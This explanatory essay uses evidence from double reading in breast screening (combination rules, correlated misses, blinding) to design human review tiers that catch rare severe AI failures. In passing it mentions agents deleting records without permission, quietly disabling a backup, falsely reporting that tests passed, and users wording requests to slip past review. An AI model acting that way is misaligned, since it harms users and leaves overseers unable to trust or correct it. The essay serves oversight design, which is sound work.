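# Multi-tier human review of AI outputs: what medical double reading shows about catching rare severe failures

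## What double reading is and how it corresponds to reviewing AI outputs

In double reading, two people examine the same medical image, such as a breast X-ray or a slide of cells, before anyone decides whether the patient needs further tests. Most European breast screening programmes use it. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar task when they have people check a model's outputs for severe failures, the few outputs or actions that would do serious harm if nobody caught them. In both tasks, almost every case is harmless, one reviewer will sometimes miss the case that matters, and a second reviewer takes time that could go to other cases. Screening programmes have counted for decades what their readers find and miss, and those counts can help anyone designing AI review to the extent that the two tasks are alike.

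The idea of double reading dates from the 1940s, when health services X-rayed whole populations for tuberculosis. The US Veterans Administration wanted to know which of four film formats detected the disease best, so five specialists read the films of about 1,200 people at one of its institutions. The choice of format made little difference, but the readers disagreed with one another. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, reported that on the standard large film one reader called 50 of 1,256 cases positive and another called 100. The specialists were also inconsistent from one reading to the next. One of them, on a first reading, missed 22% of the films that the same specialist called positive a few months later. In an article printed just before Yerushalmy's, Francis Weber, head of the federal Tuberculosis Control Division, passed on a suggestion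 that at least two people read every survey film independently until someone solved the problem.

Hospitals were slow to adopt double reading. *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023) recounts that two British radiologists were still complaining in *The Lancet* in 1955 that their country neglected the second reading. Lysen suggests several reasons, including that it would nearly double the work and that radiologists were reluctant to share that work with cheaper readers who were not physicians. The experiments also didn't match daily practice well, because doctors remembered doubtful films for months and tended to resolve them by talking to each other.

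### One mammogram, from first reader to follow-up

Norway's breast screening programme is a useful example because it publishes figures for every step. It invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram, a breast X-ray, every two years. Two radiologists read the images independently and score each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, found a median reading time of 25 seconds. If both readers give a 1, the woman receives a clear result and is invited again two years later. If either reader gives a 2 or higher, the images go to a consensus meeting, where two or sometimes three radiologists decide whether to recall her.

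Women who are recalled have further assessment, and most turn out not to have cancer. Under the English programme's *Breast screening pathway requirements* (2025), staff carry out a "triple assessment" of clinical examination, additional imaging and a needle biopsy. A pathologist examines the sample of suspicious tissue, and the result settles nearly all cases, which further study of the X-ray could not do.

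The last step happens outside the clinic, when some women with a clear result develop symptoms before their next screen and doctors diagnose an interval cancer. Programmes count these cancers because they are the main evidence of what screening missed.

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the Norwegian figures for 2004 to 2021. Out of every 10,000 examinations, about 880 went to a consensus meeting and about 320 led to recall. Assessment confirmed cancer in 59 women, and another 18 had an interval cancer. The consensus meetings cleared more than six in ten of the cases that at least one radiologist had marked.

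Other countries arrange the middle of this sequence differently. In Germany, a suspicious verdict from either reader leads to a conference that includes a head radiologist (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). When Dutch readers disagree, they may try to reach agreement, pass the case to an independent third reader, or have the second reader look again knowing what the first decided. In Scotland, a third reader decides, and the second reader can look up the first reader's opinion beforehand. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examines this access to the first opinion. In the United States, usually only one reader reviews each mammogram.

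### Measuring accuracy, and combining two verdicts

Four measures describe how well a reader, a pair of readers or a whole programme performs. Suppose 10,000 cases go through review and 100 of them are true failures (cancers in a clinic, severe failures in an AI queue). Flagging a case means deciding that it needs further examination.

| | True failure | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 320 | 400 |
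| Cleared | 20 | 9,580 | 9,600 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that are true failures, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of true failures the reviewers flag, 80 in 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases they clear, 9,580 in 9,900, or about 97%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true failures, 80 in 400, or 20%.

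These invented numbers are close to real ones. NHS England's *Record breast screening level as NHS campaign urges millions more* (2025) reports that English services referred 68,664 women for further checks in 2023–24 and found 16,677 cancers. That is a positive predictive value of 24%, and the Norwegian figures give 18%.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. If the number of true failures falls from 100 to 10 while the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity stay the same, they flag 8 true failures along with about 323 harmless cases, and positive predictive value drops from 20% to 2.4%. A manager who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that the reviewers had become careless.

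Sensitivity poses a different problem because nobody can see the 20 missed cases on the day. Programmes estimate them from interval cancers, and the estimate depends on which of those cancers count as misses. Hovda and colleagues put the sensitivity of Norwegian double reading at 76.7% if every interval cancer is a miss, but some of those tumours were not visible at screening. The English guidance on interval cancers, *Breast screening* (2024), gives rates of about 9 cancers found at screening and about 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women. Of the interval cancers, 80% had left nothing visible on the earlier mammogram, 13% had left changes too subtle for most readers to detect, and 7% were cancers that most readers would have caught. On those round figures, English sensitivity is 75% if all interval cancers count as misses and about 98% if only the last group does. Anyone who quotes a sensitivity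 for AI review will also have to decide what a reviewer could reasonably have seen.

Double reading also needs a rule for combining the two reviewers' verdicts. Under the "either" rule, a case goes forward if at least one reviewer flags it. This rule is also called "believe the positive" (Geijer and Geijer, 2018, *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*). Under the "both" rule, a case goes forward only if both reviewers flag it. In consensus, the reviewers discuss the case and reach a joint decision. In arbitration, a third reviewer or a panel decides the cases on which the first two disagree.

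Under the either rule, the second reviewer can only add flags, so the rule cannot lower sensitivity or raise specificity compared with the first reviewer alone. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) gives this as the reason for adding consensus or arbitration. Norway's programme uses the either rule to decide which cases reach the meeting, and consensus to decide which women to recall. None of the four rules catches a shared miss, which is a true failure that both reviewers clear.

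### Two queues of AI outputs

People review AI outputs in two settings, evaluation and oversight, and a review design that suits one may suit the other badly. In evaluation, the model's developer or an outside tester gives it a set of tasks before or after release, and reviewers judge the answers or read the transcripts. A transcript is the full record of a session: what the user or tester asked, what the model wrote, and, for an agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands or using websites), each action it took. In oversight, the model is in use, an automatic filter or a user's complaint flags an output or action, and a reviewer decides what to do about it, perhaps while an agent waits for permission to continue.

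In 1947, Yerushalmy distinguished mass examinations that only need to count positive cases from those that must identify which people are ill. Missed cases and false alarms partly cancel out in a count, but not when the aim is to identify people. Similarly, an evaluation that estimates how often a model gives bad medical advice only needs a count, so it can tolerate a fair amount of reviewer error if the errors run in both directions. Oversight must identify the particular outputs that are bad, and so must an evaluation that searches for a single catastrophic behaviour, since one such transcript may be reason enough to hold back a release.

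Both settings can have tiers, which are stages of review that receive cases from the stage before and either clear them or pass them up. Tiers are attractive because they concentrate failures into fewer cases. If the 10,000 cases in the table above are the first tier's queue, the second tier receives 400 cases, of which 80 are true failures, so prevalence rises from 1% to 20%. For the same total effort, the second tier could spend 25 times as long on each case. However skilled its reviewers are, though, they cannot catch the 20 failures that the first tier cleared, because they never receive them. A second reader looks at the same cases as the first and can still catch some of those 20. Breast screening combines the two methods, with two readers in the first tier and consensus and assessment as the tiers above. In an oversight queue, the first tier is usually an automatic filter, so the human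 reviewers never see the failures it clears, no matter how many reviewers there are.

### How far the comparison holds

In AI review, the mammogram corresponds to a transcript or a single output, and recalling a woman for assessment corresponds to escalating a case. The biopsy corresponds to a full investigation, in which specialists might check an agent's actions against system logs or test whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. The interval cancer corresponds to a failure that someone discovers after reviewers have cleared it.

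Double reading least resembles the review of AI outputs in what reviewers look for. Breast cancer is one disease, or a family of related ones, and Hovda and colleagues can describe its appearance on a mammogram with six categories, such as a mass, a distortion or calcifications. Severe AI failures have no comparable list. A reviewer may have to recognise workable instructions for a poison, an agent that deletes records it had no permission to touch, and a confident false statement about whether software passed its tests. Skill at recognising one of these may not carry over to the others, so a single sensitivity figure for reviewers could hide wide differences between types of failure. People who misuse a model also word their requests to slip past review, a difficulty that mammogram readers do not face.

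Some AI failures can be checked independently, such as whether an agent deleted files. For others, such as whether an answer manipulated its reader or whether a refusal would have been better, the only check may be further human opinion. Yerushalmy faced roughly the same problem, which he called "a vicious circle". He had no independent way of knowing who showed signs of tuberculosis, so he relied on group opinion, for instance by treating as positive the 61 cases that at least three of the five readers had marked on the standard film. This is workable, but it can mislabel rare failures. If only one reviewer in five has the knowledge to recognise a dangerous transcript, a majority standard counts that reviewer's correct flag as a false alarm.

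Radiologists also have the advantage of looking for a disease that changes little over time. Hovda and colleagues could pool 18 years of screens because breast cancer looked much the same in 2021 as it did in 2004. When a developer replaces a model, the new one may fail in new ways, which would make measurements of how well reviewers caught the old failures much less useful.

Failures in AI systems can also be correlated, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. One woman's tumour does not cause a tumour in another woman, but a single flaw in a model can produce thousands of bad outputs in an afternoon. This partly helps reviewers, who need to catch only one instance to learn of the rest. The result is much worse than anything in screening if no reviewer recognises that kind of flaw, because they will then miss every instance.

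The analogy to interval cancers is also weak. An untreated tumour usually grows until a doctor finds it, and cancer registries link the diagnosis to the earlier screen. Many harmful AI outputs leave no comparable record. A user who acted on bad advice may never learn that it caused the harm, so a developer that receives no reports of late failures cannot take that as proof that its review is good.

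A claim about tiered AI review can rest on measurements from medicine, on measurements of people judging AI outputs, or on an inference from the first to the second, and these deserve different degrees of trust. The medical measurements also vary in quality. The best come from working screening programmes that followed women for a year or more after a clear result, but even these have gaps. The European Commission's panel rated the certainty of its evidence as moderate for cancers found and missed and low for false alarms, partly because the accuracy studies it pooled used film mammography, which digital images have since largely replaced. The panel found no estimate of the effect on deaths. Experiments in which readers work through a prepared set of images provide somewhat weaker evidence, because the readers know they are taking part in a test.

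Inferences from medical double reading to AI review are weaker still, and they are more reliable about the direction of the effect than its size. A second reviewer will almost certainly catch some failures the first one missed, whatever the material. How many depends on how often both reviewers miss the same cases, and the rate among radiologists is a poor guide to the rate for two people reading an agent's transcript.

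## Choosing how to combine two reviewers' verdicts

When two readers disagree about a mammogram, the programme can recall the woman, clear her or ask someone else. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) compared these options using a year of routine records from 33 English centres, which screened 805,206 women. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of the women. Recalling every woman whom either reader wanted to recall would have raised that to 6.19%. In practice, the centres settled disagreements through a third reader or a discussion, and recalled 4.08%.

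So the centres recalled fewer women than the first reader alone would have, and they still found more cancers. Of the 7,055 cancers they detected, 627 (8.9%) were in women whom only the second reader had flagged. Recalls fell because arbitration also covers women whom only the first reader flagged. A single reader would have recalled all of these women, but arbitration can clear some of them, and in England this removed more recalls than the second reader's extra flags added. About 21% of the women recalled after arbitration had cancer, compared with 17% of the women the first reader flagged.

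The comparison has two weaknesses. Yee reports in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening* that only 12 of the 33 centres hid the first verdict from the second reader, which means many of the second opinions were not independent. The first readers also knew that a colleague would look at the same images, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warned that someone reading alone might perform differently. The same doubt applies to any estimate of single reading from a double-reading programme.

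### Four rules applied to the same women

*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) covers only the 401,682 women in the same trial, at 22 centres, whose two readers reported working without seeing each other's verdicts. For 86,287 of these women it was a first screen, so the readers had no earlier images for comparison. The table sorts those first screens by the two verdicts. "Cancer" here means any breast cancer diagnosed at that screen, before the next one or at the next one.

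| Verdicts | Cancer | No cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readers recall | 687 | 4,492 | 13.3% |
| Only the first recalls | 51 | 3,025 | 1.7% |
| Only the second recalls | 80 | 2,386 | 3.2% |
| Neither recalls | 461 | 75,105 | 0.6% |
| Total | 1,279 | 85,008 | 1.5% |

Each rule adds up these rows differently: the both rule takes only the top row, and the either rule takes the top three.

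| Rule | Women with cancer recalled | Sensitivity | False flags | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 738 | 57.7% | 7,517 | 91.2% |
| Second reader alone | 767 | 60.0% | 6,878 | 91.9% |
| Either rule | 818 | 64.0% | 9,903 | 88.4% |
| Both rule | 687 | 53.7% | 4,492 | 94.7% |
| Arbitration | 720 to 818 | 56.3% to 64.0% | 5,673 to 5,771 | 93.2% to 93.3% |

The counts give only a range for the arbitration row, from 720 to 818 women with cancer recalled. The centres recalled 6,491 women in the end and detected cancer in 720 of them at that screen, which sets the minimum. The maximum is the 818 women with cancer whom at least one reader had flagged.

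All of these sensitivities look poor, mainly because the 1,279 cancers include 559 found after the screen, many of which were not visible at the time. The differences between the rules are therefore more informative than the sensitivities themselves. Recalling a woman also does not always lead to a cancer being detected. At least one reader flagged 818 women who had cancer by the next screen, but the centres found only 720 cancers at the time. In the other 98 cases, arbitration may have cleared the woman, assessment may have found nothing, or the tumour may have developed later. The "no cancer" column has a smaller flaw, since it includes 4,641 women for whom the researchers had no data from the next screen.

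The either rule and the both rule differ only in how they treat cases where the readers disagree. The readers disagreed about 5,542 women, of whom 131 (2.4%) had cancer, not far above the 1.5% among all the women screened. A flag from only one reader was therefore weak evidence of cancer, while 13% of the women flagged by both readers had it.

Whether weak evidence justifies an investigation depends on what a miss costs. Suppose the disagreements contain T true failures and F harmless cases. The either rule catches those T failures, which the both rule would clear, and it pays for them with F needless investigations. It is the better of the two when

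cost of a missed failure ÷ cost of a needless investigation > F ÷ T.

At first screens F ÷ T was 5,411 ÷ 131, or about 41. At later screens, where readers could compare the images with earlier ones, it was about 15. Quinn and colleagues' data cover 315,395 women at these later screens, 5,577 of them with cancer. The either rule would have recalled 3,113 of those 5,577 (55.8%) with 13,095 false flags, and the both rule 2,564 (46.0%) with 4,924. (The published table prints that last figure as 4,492, but its own totals require 4,924.)

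A team that reviews AI outputs can estimate the same ratio by fully investigating every disagreement in a trial batch. As failures become rarer, the ratio rises and positive predictive value falls. If cancer had been a tenth as common at first screens, the ratio would have been above 400. The either rule could still be right at that ratio if a miss might kill people and an investigation takes an hour, but it would be hard to defend if a miss would only embarrass the developer.

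These rules select cases for another look, and none gives a usable count of failures. At first screens, even the rule that required both readers to flag a case flagged 5,179 women, four times the number who had cancer. An evaluation team that reports the share of transcripts its reviewers flagged, without confirming the flags, could overstate a model's failure rate by a similar factor or more.

The either rule also works less well when both reviewers flag readily. Quinn and colleagues grouped readers by how often they recalled women, and agreement was lowest when both readers in a pair had high recall rates. Such readers appeared to recall different women, most of whom had no cancer, and the either rule keeps both readers' false flags. English quality guidelines recommend pairing a reader who recalls many women with one who recalls few, although Quinn and colleagues note that this is hard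 to arrange in a busy unit.

Danish records give firmer evidence of what happens when readers settle their disagreements. von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammography*, matched the verdicts on 54,808 women to the national pathology register. Of the 578 women with cancer, the first reader flagged 379 (65.6%) and the second 356 (61.6%). After consensus, with a third reader if necessary, the programme recalled 416 (72.0%). Consensus produced 1,288 false flags, compared with 1,560 for the first reader and 1,291 for the second. It therefore raised sensitivity by 6 to 10 percentage points without loss of specificity.

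In some programmes, double reading finds more cancers but also raises more false flags. The European Commission's panel pooled three accuracy studies and put sensitivity at 83% for double reading with consensus or arbitration, against 75% for single reading. Its evidence on false flags conflicted. The accuracy studies suggested about 10 fewer per 1,000 women with double reading, while a separate set of cohort studies suggested about 4 more. The panel conditionally recommended double reading. The gain in sensitivity is the more dependable result, and the effect on false flags seems to vary with how readily the readers flag cases and how strict the third reader is about clearing them.

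### What the either rule costs in use

The English figures for the either rule are partly hypothetical, because arbitration cleared many of the flagged women before anyone examined them. The programme in one southern region of the Netherlands applied the rule in practice. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screens there from 2013 to 2015, each read by two radiologists who did not see each other's verdicts.

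The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader added 612, of whom 82 had cancer. The detection rate rose from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screens, and false flags rose from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000. If all the interval cancers count as misses, sensitivity rose from about 71% to 81%. Positive predictive value fell slightly, from 21.0% to 19.7%.

Double reading added about six and a half false flags for each extra cancer it found, compared with fewer than four for each cancer the first reader found. The ratio was higher in England, where the flags that only the second reader raised at later screens included more than ten harmless cases for every cancer. Dutch readers recall few women, which probably explains part of the difference. A rule that acts on either reviewer's flag is easiest to sustain when each reviewer flags few cases.

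The extra investigations were also less invasive than usual. Of the 612 extra women, 69% needed only further imaging, compared with 59% of those the first reader had recalled, and the rest had a biopsy. A false flag is therefore less of a burden when the next stage can dismiss it quickly. For AI outputs, the burden is small if a specialist can clear the flag in two minutes by checking a system log, and larger if the flag interrupts an agent's work or suspends a user's account until someone has time to look.

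Coolen and colleagues point out that reading was a minor expense. The programme cost €66 per examination in 2014, and less than a tenth of that went to the radiologists. A transcript may take an hour to read, while a mammogram takes under a minute, so in AI review the second reading could well cost more than following up the false flags it produces.

### Whether the extra catches are the ones that matter

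These comparisons give every cancer equal weight, but the ones that only the second reader found were milder on average. In the English cohort, 30.5% were ductal carcinoma in situ, which is still confined to the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the others. The invasive ones averaged 14.2 mm across, compared with 16.7 mm for the other invasive cancers, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. They were also lower in grade, meaning that their cells looked less abnormal and they were likely to grow more slowly. Yee reports that 14.9% were grade 3, the most aggressive grade, compared with 20.9% of the invasive cancers that the first reader had flagged.

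Together, these percentages imply that the second reader increased the number of cancers found by about 10%, but the number of grade 3 invasive cancers by only about 6%, or about 60 cancers. Under the either rule, finding those 60 would have taken 11,562 extra recalls, or roughly 190 for each one, compared with 18 for each extra cancer of any kind.

Smaller datasets give a less uniform picture:

- In the Dutch study, 59% of the extra invasive cancers were grade 1, the mildest, against 40% of the first reader's. The share of grade 3 was no lower, though, at 9 of 61 against 63 of 508, and the tumours were otherwise similar.
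- In Spain, Posso and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, found that double reading added 25% more in situ cancers but only 4.5% more invasive ones. This came down to six cancers of one kind and five of the other.
- At one hospital trust in Swindon, Kimura, Hobson and colleagues (2024), in *Single reader cancers*, reviewed 132 cancers that only one of the two readers had called. Of the invasive ones, 28% were grade 3.
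- At King's College Hospital in London, readers had disagreed on 57 of 670 cancers. Batohi, Rahim and colleagues (2013), in *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography*, found that 85% of the abnormalities were 15 mm or smaller, but that the mix of tumour types matched the rest.

The extra cancers are therefore smaller fairly consistently, and probably milder on average, but a real minority of them are dangerous.

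Defenders of double reading reply that screening is meant to find small tumours, such as a 14 mm cancer that has not yet reached the lymph nodes. The difficulty is overdiagnosis, the detection of tumours that would never have harmed the woman in her lifetime. Taylor-Phillips et al. and Coolen et al. both acknowledge that some of the extra cancers may be of this kind.

If the second reader found only harmless tumours, double reading would not reduce interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due. The European Commission's panel pooled three cohort studies and estimated that double reading lowers interval cancers from 220 to 172 per 100,000 screens, a fall of 22%. At least some of the extra cancers it finds would therefore have caused symptoms. But in the panel's estimates by stage, most of the extra cancers were early ones. Per 100,000 screens, double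 reading found about nine more cancers that were in situ or at stage I and about three more at stages II and III, with no difference at stage IV. These estimates come from only two studies, and none of the differences was statistically clear.

The defence applies poorly to AI outputs. A small tumour matters because it can grow, but a slightly rude or wrong answer does not usually become catastrophic after the user has read it, so catching it early prevents only a small harm. However, a mild failure can be the first visible sign of a flaw that will produce severe failures elsewhere, as with an agent that ignores a trivial restriction and would also ignore an important one. Developers have reason to log such cases, but they should not count them as severe failures caught.

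A team that cares only about severe failures should therefore measure how many more of them a second reviewer catches. A second reviewer who increases total catches by 10% may increase severe ones by 6%, as in England, or not at all. Teams should not use the English percentages as an estimate for AI review, because larger tumours are usually both more dangerous and easier to see on a mammogram. In a transcript, severe failures can be harder to notice than minor ones. An agent may disable a backup in one unremarkable command among hundreds, while a harmless insult is obvious. If the worst failures are also the hardest to notice, the additional failures a second reviewer catches could be more serious than those the first reviewer catches.

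### Rules for three or more reviewers

With more than two reviewers, there are options between the either rule and the both rule. A "k-of-n" rule escalates a case when at least k of its n reviewers flag it. The either rule is 1 of 2, the both rule is 2 of 2, and a majority of three is 2 of 3. Researchers also call the threshold k a quorum.

Majority voting can miss rare failures even when each reviewer is right about most cases. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) shows why relying on this result can mislead. The theorem treats accuracy as a single number, but a reviewer can err in two ways, by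 missing a failure or by flagging a harmless case. When 99% of cases are harmless, a reviewer who misses most failures can still be right about 95% of cases. A large enough group of such reviewers, voting by majority, would clear every case, including all the failures, and still be right 99% of the time.

The remedy is to choose the threshold from both error rates. In a large group, the share of reviewers who flag a case is close to each reviewer's sensitivity if the case is a true failure, and close to the false-flag rate if it is harmless. A threshold between those two values separates the failures from the harmless cases. As an invented example of the effect in a small group, suppose each of five reviewers catches 45% of severe failures, wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases, and errs independently of the others.

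| Rule | Severe failures caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 45% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 95% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 74% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 41% | 0.1% |

A majority vote catches fewer failures than one reviewer alone, and with 15 reviewers its sensitivity would fall to 35%. The 2-of-5 rule does better than a single reviewer on both measures. Real reviewers tend to miss the same cases, so actual gains will be smaller.

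Marshall and colleagues' argument also implies that the group should act on fewer than half of the votes when failures are rare or false flags have serious consequences. A sensible reviewer becomes reluctant to flag under those conditions, and so catches less than half of the failures. Requiring a majority to guard against false alarms would apply the same caution twice.

Measurements on radiologists support the general idea. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, used the independent verdicts of 101 American radiologists on a test set of 182 mammograms. They drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists, set the threshold for flagging a case on half of the images and tested it on the other half. On average, a single radiologist flagged 76.2% of the cancers and 33.6% of the healthy cases. A group of five flagged 86.1% of the cancers and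 about the same share of healthy cases as a single radiologist. With a stricter threshold, a group of five flagged the same share of cancers as a single radiologist but only 22.6% of the healthy cases. The gains levelled off at about nine radiologists.

The false-flag rate of 33.6% is several times what readers produce in English screening, and the radiologists knew they were taking a test. The sizes of these gains are therefore a poor guide to what a working queue would see, but a review team should still be able to trade them between sensitivity and specificity. Wolf and colleagues also tried giving more accurate radiologists more weight in the vote, which helped slightly. A review team could do this only if it knew how accurate each reviewer was, and severe failures may be too rare to measure that.

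Combining verdicts works less well when reviewers differ greatly in skill. Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018), in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, pooled the verdicts of chiropractors and radiologists on lower-back X-rays. Pooling raised sensitivity and specificity, but groups of very unequal raters did worse than their best member. If escalation requires several flags, the one reviewer who knows enough to recognise a dangerous transcript can also be outvoted. A single flag from a specialist should therefore be enough to escalate a case in that person's field.

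Extra readers do not have to be experts of the same kind. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) describes a Dutch study that added radiographers, the staff who take the X-rays. Two radiographers jointly judged each of 106,093 film mammograms, and two radiologists then read it without knowing the radiographers' verdict. In total, 770 women had cancer, counting cancers that appeared within two years.

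| Readers and rule | Women referred | Cancers found | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,315 | 492 | 63.9% | 37.4% |
| Two radiologists, consensus | 1,448 | 528 | 68.6% | 36.5% |
| One radiologist or the radiographer pair | 2,076 | 579 | 75.2% | 27.9% |
| Two radiologists (consensus) or the radiographer pair | 2,161 | 592 | 76.9% | 27.4% |

One radiologist with a pair of radiographers found more cancers than two radiologists did, but also referred 43% more women. The radiographers may have helped partly because their reading was more independent. The second radiologist could see the first one's opinion, but the radiologists could not see the radiographers'. For AI review, this suggests trying a second reviewer with different training before hiring another with the same training as the first, as long as the next stage can handle the extra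 flagged outputs.

Adding a second radiologist produced about three false flags for each additional cancer found, and adding radiographers to two radiologists produced about ten. Extra readers also brought diminishing gains outside screening. In one small study of lung nodules that Geijer and Geijer reviewed, sensitivity rose from 64% with one reader to 79% with two and 87% with three.

The eight radiologists in Duijm and colleagues' study ranged in sensitivity from 51.5% to 75.0%. The two who specialised in breast imaging made 25 of the 37 detections that only a second reader made. Assigning the strongest reviewers to the second reading may therefore help as much as adding a third reviewer.

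Since most cases are plainly harmless, reading all of them five times would waste most of the effort. Wolf and colleagues suggest having two people read everything and calling in a larger group only when those two disagree. At the English first screens, that would have meant extra readings for 6.4% of the women. The larger group could have found at most the 131 cancers among those disagreements, and would never have seen the 461 among the cases that both readers had cleared.

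## Keeping the second review independent

The 461 cancers that both English readers cleared are more than twice as many as two independent readers would have missed together. The comparison rests on a short formula. Score a reviewer 1 for missing a failure and 0 for catching it. Both reviewers miss it only when the product of their scores is 1, and the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. For reviewers with sensitivities s₁ and s₂, therefore,

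chance that both miss = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) + c,

where c is the covariance of their misses. It is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the two reviewers tend to miss the same cases, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

At the first screens that Quinn and colleagues studied, the first reader missed 541 of the 1,279 cancers (42.3%) and the second missed 512 (40.0%). If their misses had been independent, both readers would have missed about 217 cancers (16.9%). They both missed 461 (36.0%), so c was about 19 percentage points. An independent second reader of the same sensitivity would have caught about 324 of the 541 cancers that the first reader missed, but the actual second readers caught 80. At later screens, both readers missed 2,464 cancers, compared with about 1,344 expected under independence.

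Tumours that nobody could have seen inflate these figures. According to the English guidance, only about one in five interval cancers had left any visible change on the earlier mammogram. If the same was true of the 461 shared misses, about 92 of them were visible, whereas readers who erred independently would both have missed 27. The excess would disappear only if about 6 or fewer of the 461 had been visible. Readers almost certainly miss the same cancers more often than they would by chance, but the size of the effect depends on which cancers count as visible.

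Correlation between reviewers' misses matters because it makes the shared-miss rate higher than the product of their individual miss rates. If two reviewers each miss 20% of severe failures, multiplication gives a shared-miss rate of 4%. If their misses were as strongly correlated as those at the English first screens, the rate would be about 17%, or 12% if only those 92 shared misses were visible.

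### Why reviewers miss the same cases

Copying cannot explain much of this overlap, because these readers reported working without seeing each other's verdicts, though the researchers acknowledge that some may have looked anyway. Two people can miss the same case without any contact because the case is hard. Suppose half of all severe failures are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then misses 40% overall, and multiplying the two rates gives 16% missed by both. But two reviewers working separately would both miss 1% of the easy failures and 49% of the hard ones, an average of 25%. The additional 9 points come entirely from the variation in difficulty.

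Two reviewers trained on the same guidelines and examples will also probably both overlook a kind of failure that the guidelines omit. A team can reduce this overlap by choosing reviewers with different training. For example, if one reviewer misses 10% of the failures of one type and 70% of another, equally common type, and a colleague has the opposite weakness, each misses 40% overall. If their misses are independent within each type, both reviewers miss only 7% of failures, compared with 16% if their misses were independent overall.

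Reviewers also miss the same cases when one of them sees the other's verdict and goes along with it. A blinded second review, in which the second reviewer doesn't see the first verdict, prevents this. Reviewers can still miss the same cases because the cases are hard or because the reviewers had the same training, so even with blinding, a team cannot assume that their misses are independent.

### What blinding changed in England

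Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, measured how the first reader's verdict influenced the second reader's, using data on 1,119,191 women at 43 centres from the same English trial as Quinn and colleagues. The screening software can mask the first reader's opinion by showing only the word "Entered", as it did for 34% of the women. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screen, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see that verdict and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader cleared her, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time either way. Second readers seem to have copied some decisions to recall, but there was no sign that they copied decisions to clear.

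When the second reader copies a flag, a disagreement that would have gone to arbitration becomes an agreement, which at most centres leads straight to recall. The difference between 74.7% and 69.8% means that, for every 1,000 women the first reader flags, about 49 more skip arbitration when the second reader can see the verdict. Arbitration would have cleared many of them. At the first screens in Quinn and colleagues' data, it cleared roughly three in four of the women only one reader flagged, assuming that the centres recalled everyone both readers flagged.

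The final results fit this explanation. Positive predictive value was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without, and blinding was associated with about two fewer false flags per 1,000 women. The centres detected cancer in 0.88% of women with blinding and 0.86% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Sensitivity, counting interval cancers over three years, was 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without. Blinding may therefore have prevented some needless recalls in England, but there is no good evidence that it prevented missed cancers. It added little burden, since the share of cases on which readers disagreed rose only from 3.37% to 3.57%.

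Even the effect on false flags is uncertain, because most centres used one method almost all the time and may have differed in other ways. First readers had no earlier verdict to copy, but they also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%). In the six centres that used both methods, recall rates were again lower with blinding, which makes a real effect more plausible. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that first readers may behave differently when they expect a colleague to see their verdict.

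### Why the Dutch result was different

Blinding had a different benefit in a Dutch programme that recalled every woman on whom its readers disagreed. The programme alternated between blinded and unblinded reading each month for two years, which makes differences between centres much less of a concern. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (2014) reports the results for 87,487 screens. With blinding, sensitivity was 83% rather than 76%, and false flags were 2.6% of screens rather than 2.2%. The blinded months had 0.6 fewer interval cancers and 4.4 more recalls per 1,000 women.

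The effect of copying depends on the rule for disagreements:

| What the second reviewer copies | Either rule | Arbitration of disagreements | Both rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flag | No change, since one flag is enough | The case skips arbitration, which adds false flags | The case goes forward without a real second opinion, which adds false flags |
| A clear verdict | The pair loses a possible catch | The arbiter never sees a possible catch | No change, since one clear verdict is enough |

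The Dutch programme used the either rule, so second readers could not change who was recalled by copying the first reader's flags. Yet the recall rate was 2.8% when second readers could see the first verdict and 3.3% when they could not. Those who saw it must have held back some flags that they would have raised on their own, which the English second readers apparently did not do. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that a flag from only one reader sent a woman to hospital in the Dutch programme but only sent her images to arbitration in the English one. A second reader might hesitate more to overrule a colleague when nobody will check the decision.

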